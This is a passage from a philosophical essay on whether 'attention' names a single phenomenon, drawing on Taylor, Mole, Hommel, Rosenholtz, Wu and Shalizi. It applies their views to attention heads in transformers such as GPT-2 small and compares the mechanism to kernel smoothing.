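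In an earlier version of the account, Watzl explained attention as making some parts of experience more central than others. Taylor criticised this as circular, seeing no way to understand "central" except as "attended to". Watzl now accepts that we can't define priority in other terms, and compares it to knowledge and perception, which may also be impossible to define. We can still describe what priority does. This defence is reasonable for human minds, where we already have examples to point to, but it helps little with a transformer, because we would need an independent way to recognise priority there.

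### Many kinds, or many selectors

In *Attention, Psychology and Pluralism*, Taylor argues that the search for a single theory of attention is mistaken and that psychologists use several concepts of attention, each suited to a different purpose, much as biologists use several concepts of species. Taylor's claim is about these concepts, not about whether attention is a natural kind. A category can have a precise definition without being a natural kind, as with the planets beyond the orbit of the moon.

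One of Taylor's cases is GY, a patient with blindsight, who could respond to things in part of the visual field without being aware of them. An arrow in GY's healthy field pointed to a place in the blind field. GY responded faster to a disc there than to one elsewhere, but never reported seeing a disc. The experimenters concluded that GY had attended to the disc without awareness. They used "attention" to mean the selection of information, probably at a fairly high level of processing, since simpler forms of selection were already known to occur without awareness.

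Other researchers study executive attention, which they define as resolving conflicts among thoughts, feelings and responses. In their task, people report which way a middle arrow points while the arrows on either side point the same way or the opposite way. Someone who takes 520 milliseconds when the arrows agree and 600 when they disagree has a conflict score of 80 milliseconds. Taylor argues that having to select the middle arrow doesn't make selection part of the concept of executive attention. Memory tests also require people to select information from a display, and nobody concludes that memory is a form of selection.

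Wu could reply that people still select the middle arrow as a target in order to respond, so one principle covers both cases. Taylor's best answer is that a principle can cover every case without being what researchers need to explain any of them. The umbrella term may still be useful. *Attention*, a taxonomy by Kaldas, compares it to "shopping", a broad word that economists can use even though people shop in many different ways.

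Pluralism about kinds of attention leaves open how many acts of attention are occurring. A person tracking four discs may be selecting targets, resolving conflicts with distractors and staying alert, which could be three kinds of attention. The split-brain patient may have separate mechanisms for search but a shared one for following cues, as Luck and colleagues proposed. In the "Mary" circuit, the name movers resemble selective attention, and the S-inhibition heads, which steer them away from "John", partly resemble conflict resolution. These resemblances are only functional, but they give a pluralist a reason to distinguish heads that use the same formula.

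Another argument for many attentions is based on counting independent selectors. Two selectors count as two attentions if they can favour different targets at the same moment without either taking resources from the other. By this test, the person tracking four discs has roughly two attentions, one for each side of the visual field, because targets on the same side share a resource. The split-brain patient has two because they can run two independent searches at once. GPT-2 small has up to 12 at once at the last word, one for each head in a layer.

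This test is too permissive. Photoreceptors in the retina also select independently, each responding to certain wavelengths of light, and nobody thinks that a person has millions of attentions. A defender can require selectors to be flexible. A photoreceptor always responds to the same wavelengths, whereas a name mover switches to "John" when researchers reverse the signals that guide it. This requirement would exclude photoreceptors, and probably also heads that always attend to the previous token, but it gives no reason to call each flexible selector an attention rather than one component of an attention.

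### Attending as a way of doing things

The philosopher Christopher Mole denies that any process in the mind is attention. He compares attending to a manner of acting, such as walking hastily, which requires no separate process of haste. In his 2011 book, as quoted by Taylor, Mole proposes that a person performs a task attentively if none of the mental resources they could use for it, with understanding, are being used for something else. He calls this cognitive unison.

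On Mole's view, tracking four discs is one task, which a person either does attentively or doesn't, so it doesn't involve four separate attentions. A split-brain patient whose hemispheres search the two halves of a display can also be doing one task in unison. If the hemispheres worked on unrelated tasks, whether the patient did both attentively would depend on whether each hemisphere could use the other's resources. If neither could, the patient might do both attentively, because doing a task attentively requires unison only among the resources that can be used for it.

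Taylor objects that unison ignores how much effort goes into the task. On that view, a driver who uses 10% of the relevant resources for driving and leaves the rest idle is driving attentively, while one who uses 95% for driving and 5% to think about dinner is not, even though the second driver is far safer. Mole can reply that the second driver is attending to a combined task of driving and thinking about dinner, but Taylor finds it odd that someone could attend to the combination without attending to either part. Requiring only that some of the resources serve the task would make even absent-minded walking count as attentive.

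Taylor's objection is especially strong for transformers. A model whose heads are mostly idle would count as working attentively, as long as the few active heads serve the task. Whether a model counts as attentive also depends on how we describe the task. While GPT-2 small is predicting "Mary", it also computes keys and values that later words will use. Some of this computation doesn't serve the task if the task is to produce this one word, but if the task is to continue the text, everything may be in unison. Mole's definition avoids this problem for people by taking the task from the agent's own point of view. It is unclear whether a model has a point of view that could determine its task.

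### Doing without the word

In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) recommend that scientists stop using "attention" as the name of a particular system. They list so many abilities that the word covers, from ignoring distractions to searching, doing two tasks at once and staying focused, that a single mechanism is unlikely to explain them all. Researchers also use the word for both what they want to explain and the explanation. It is circular to say that people respond faster at a cued place because they attend to it if the only evidence that they attend to it is their faster response. Britt Anderson (2021), in *Stop Paying Attention to Attention*, likewise argues that treating attention as a thing keeps psychologists from looking for the real causes.

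Hommel and colleagues also question the boundary between attention and action. Researchers have argued for decades about whether the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, guides attention or reflects what an animal intends to do. When people reach for a target, their hands often veer towards or away from other objects. If they finished selecting the target before moving, their hands should go straight to it, so selection seems to continue during the movement.

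We could describe all three cases without the word "attention". The top speed at which people can track objects falls with each added target, split-brain patients search two sides at nearly twice the speed of one, and GPT-2 small computes 144 sets of weights per token. But these descriptions leave out the ordinary fact that an experimenter can ask someone to attend to four discs and the person knows what to do. Watzl (2022), in *What attention is. The priority structure account*, points out that psychologists didn't introduce attention as a theoretical concept. Hommel and colleagues can accept this ordinary fact, because they are arguing against the idea that one dedicated system lies behind it.

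### The 2025 exchange

In *Visual Attention in Crisis*, Ruth Rosenholtz describes banning the word "attention" in the laboratory for a year so that everyone had to say more precisely what they meant. The ban led Rosenholtz to conclude that many results psychologists attribute to attention have other causes, especially the limits of peripheral vision.

People are slow to find a T among Ls. A standard explanation is that they must attend to the letters one at a time. Rosenholtz instead proposes that vision away from the point of gaze records crowded areas as summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, which don't preserve how each letter's strokes fit together. This could also explain why two standard tests of whether a task requires attention disagree. People find it hard to pick out one kind of scene among many, but they can easily judge a single scene at the edge of vision while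 doing another task in the centre. The results may differ because the search display is more crowded.

Rosenholtz compares the growing list of attentional mechanisms to the extra circles that astronomers once added to the planets' orbits to keep the earth at the centre. Those circles at least improved astronomers' predictions. Researchers who add "diffuse attention" to the list often don't say what information it provides or whether it shares a limit with focused attention. Rosenholtz proposes instead that all perception involves performing a task, and that there is a limit to how complex the task can be.

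On this proposal, tracking four discs could be one complex task. But the measure of complexity would have to explain why adding targets reduces how much the brain enhances each one, while speeding up the discs lowers accuracy without changing the enhancement.

Commentators disagree about the crisis. Posner (2025), in *Building attention on a firm foundation*, denies that there is one and argues that existing research can accommodate the findings on visual search. Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, agrees that researchers should often avoid treating attention as a mechanism. For Wu, the real crisis is that researchers keep introducing different mechanisms, often poorly specified, and calling each one attention. On this view, attention is what we want to explain, so it can't also be the explanation. In *Attention*, a Vision Sciences Society symposium, Wu supported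 this by comparing ordinary cues with cues that appear after a display has gone and point to something people remember. Wu argued that both involve the same kind of attention, despite the usual division between external and internal attention.

Research on transformers also has a growing list of named heads, including induction heads, name movers and retrieval heads. These labels are less open to Wu's complaint, because researchers can compute a head's weights and see what changes when they remove the head. The complaint would apply if we treated every label as a new kind of attention, because a name mover and an S-inhibition head may both be parts of one selection.

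### A weighted average under another name

Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, argues that the engineers' mechanism has nothing to do with psychological attention. It is a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that Nadaraya and Watson published independently in 1964. To estimate an unknown value, the method averages known values and gives more weight to those from similar cases:

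estimate = Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σ K(xᵢ, x₀)

Here x₀ is the new case, each xᵢ is a known case with the value yᵢ, and K measures how similar two cases are. Suppose we want to estimate the temperature in a village from two weather stations. If the nearer one measures 20 degrees and has a similarity of 3, and the other measures 12 degrees and has a similarity of 1, the estimate is (3 × 20 + 1 × 12) / 4, or 18 degrees.

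An attention head does the same calculation, with the query as the new case, the keys as the known cases and e to the power of the score as the similarity. A model with several heads runs several smoothers and combines their results. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues with first publishing the connection, in 2019.

The mathematics is right, but it doesn't settle whether a model attends. One of Shalizi's two reasons for thinking that it doesn't is that human attention is selective, whereas a smoother gives some weight to everything. This difference is smaller than it seems, because people also process things they are trying to ignore, as Eriksen and St. James's experiments with incompatible letters showed. Watzl thinks attention orders things rather than filtering them, so the background always remains part of it.

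Shalizi's other reason is that what an animal attends to depends on its current state, while what a head attends to depends only on similarity. This fairly describes a single head with a fixed query, but in a deep transformer earlier layers shape the query, as the S-inhibition heads do for the name movers. The same name can therefore get more or less weight depending on what the model has already computed, whether or not that counts as a state like an animal's.

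Shalizi's position is stronger as a point about the formula. Nobody thinks that the village or the weather stations attend to anything, yet the calculation is the same, so softmax weights can't be sufficient for attention. They might still help implement it, since a psychologist can describe the same process both as a person selecting a target and as neurons adding up signals. Anyone who credits a transformer with attention has to find whatever else attention requires in how the whole system uses its heads.

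### A model of one's own attention

One candidate for that ingredient is a self-model. In neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, which helps to control it and leads people to say that they are aware of things. A transformer with such a model would have to summarise many sets of weights, and a simple average would be misleading. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, more than 60% of all the attention weight goes to the first token, which contributes little. A useful summary would have to track which tokens influence the answer, ignore idle heads and combine heads that promote a name with heads that suppress it. A later layer would have to infer this, because heads write their outputs to the residual stream but not their weights. For "Mary", the summary might be "attending to Mary, not John", which describes a single focus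 although there were many selections. A model's report of having one attention would therefore be little evidence of how many it had. The same caution applies to people, whose impression of a single spotlight may come from the simplicity of the self-model.
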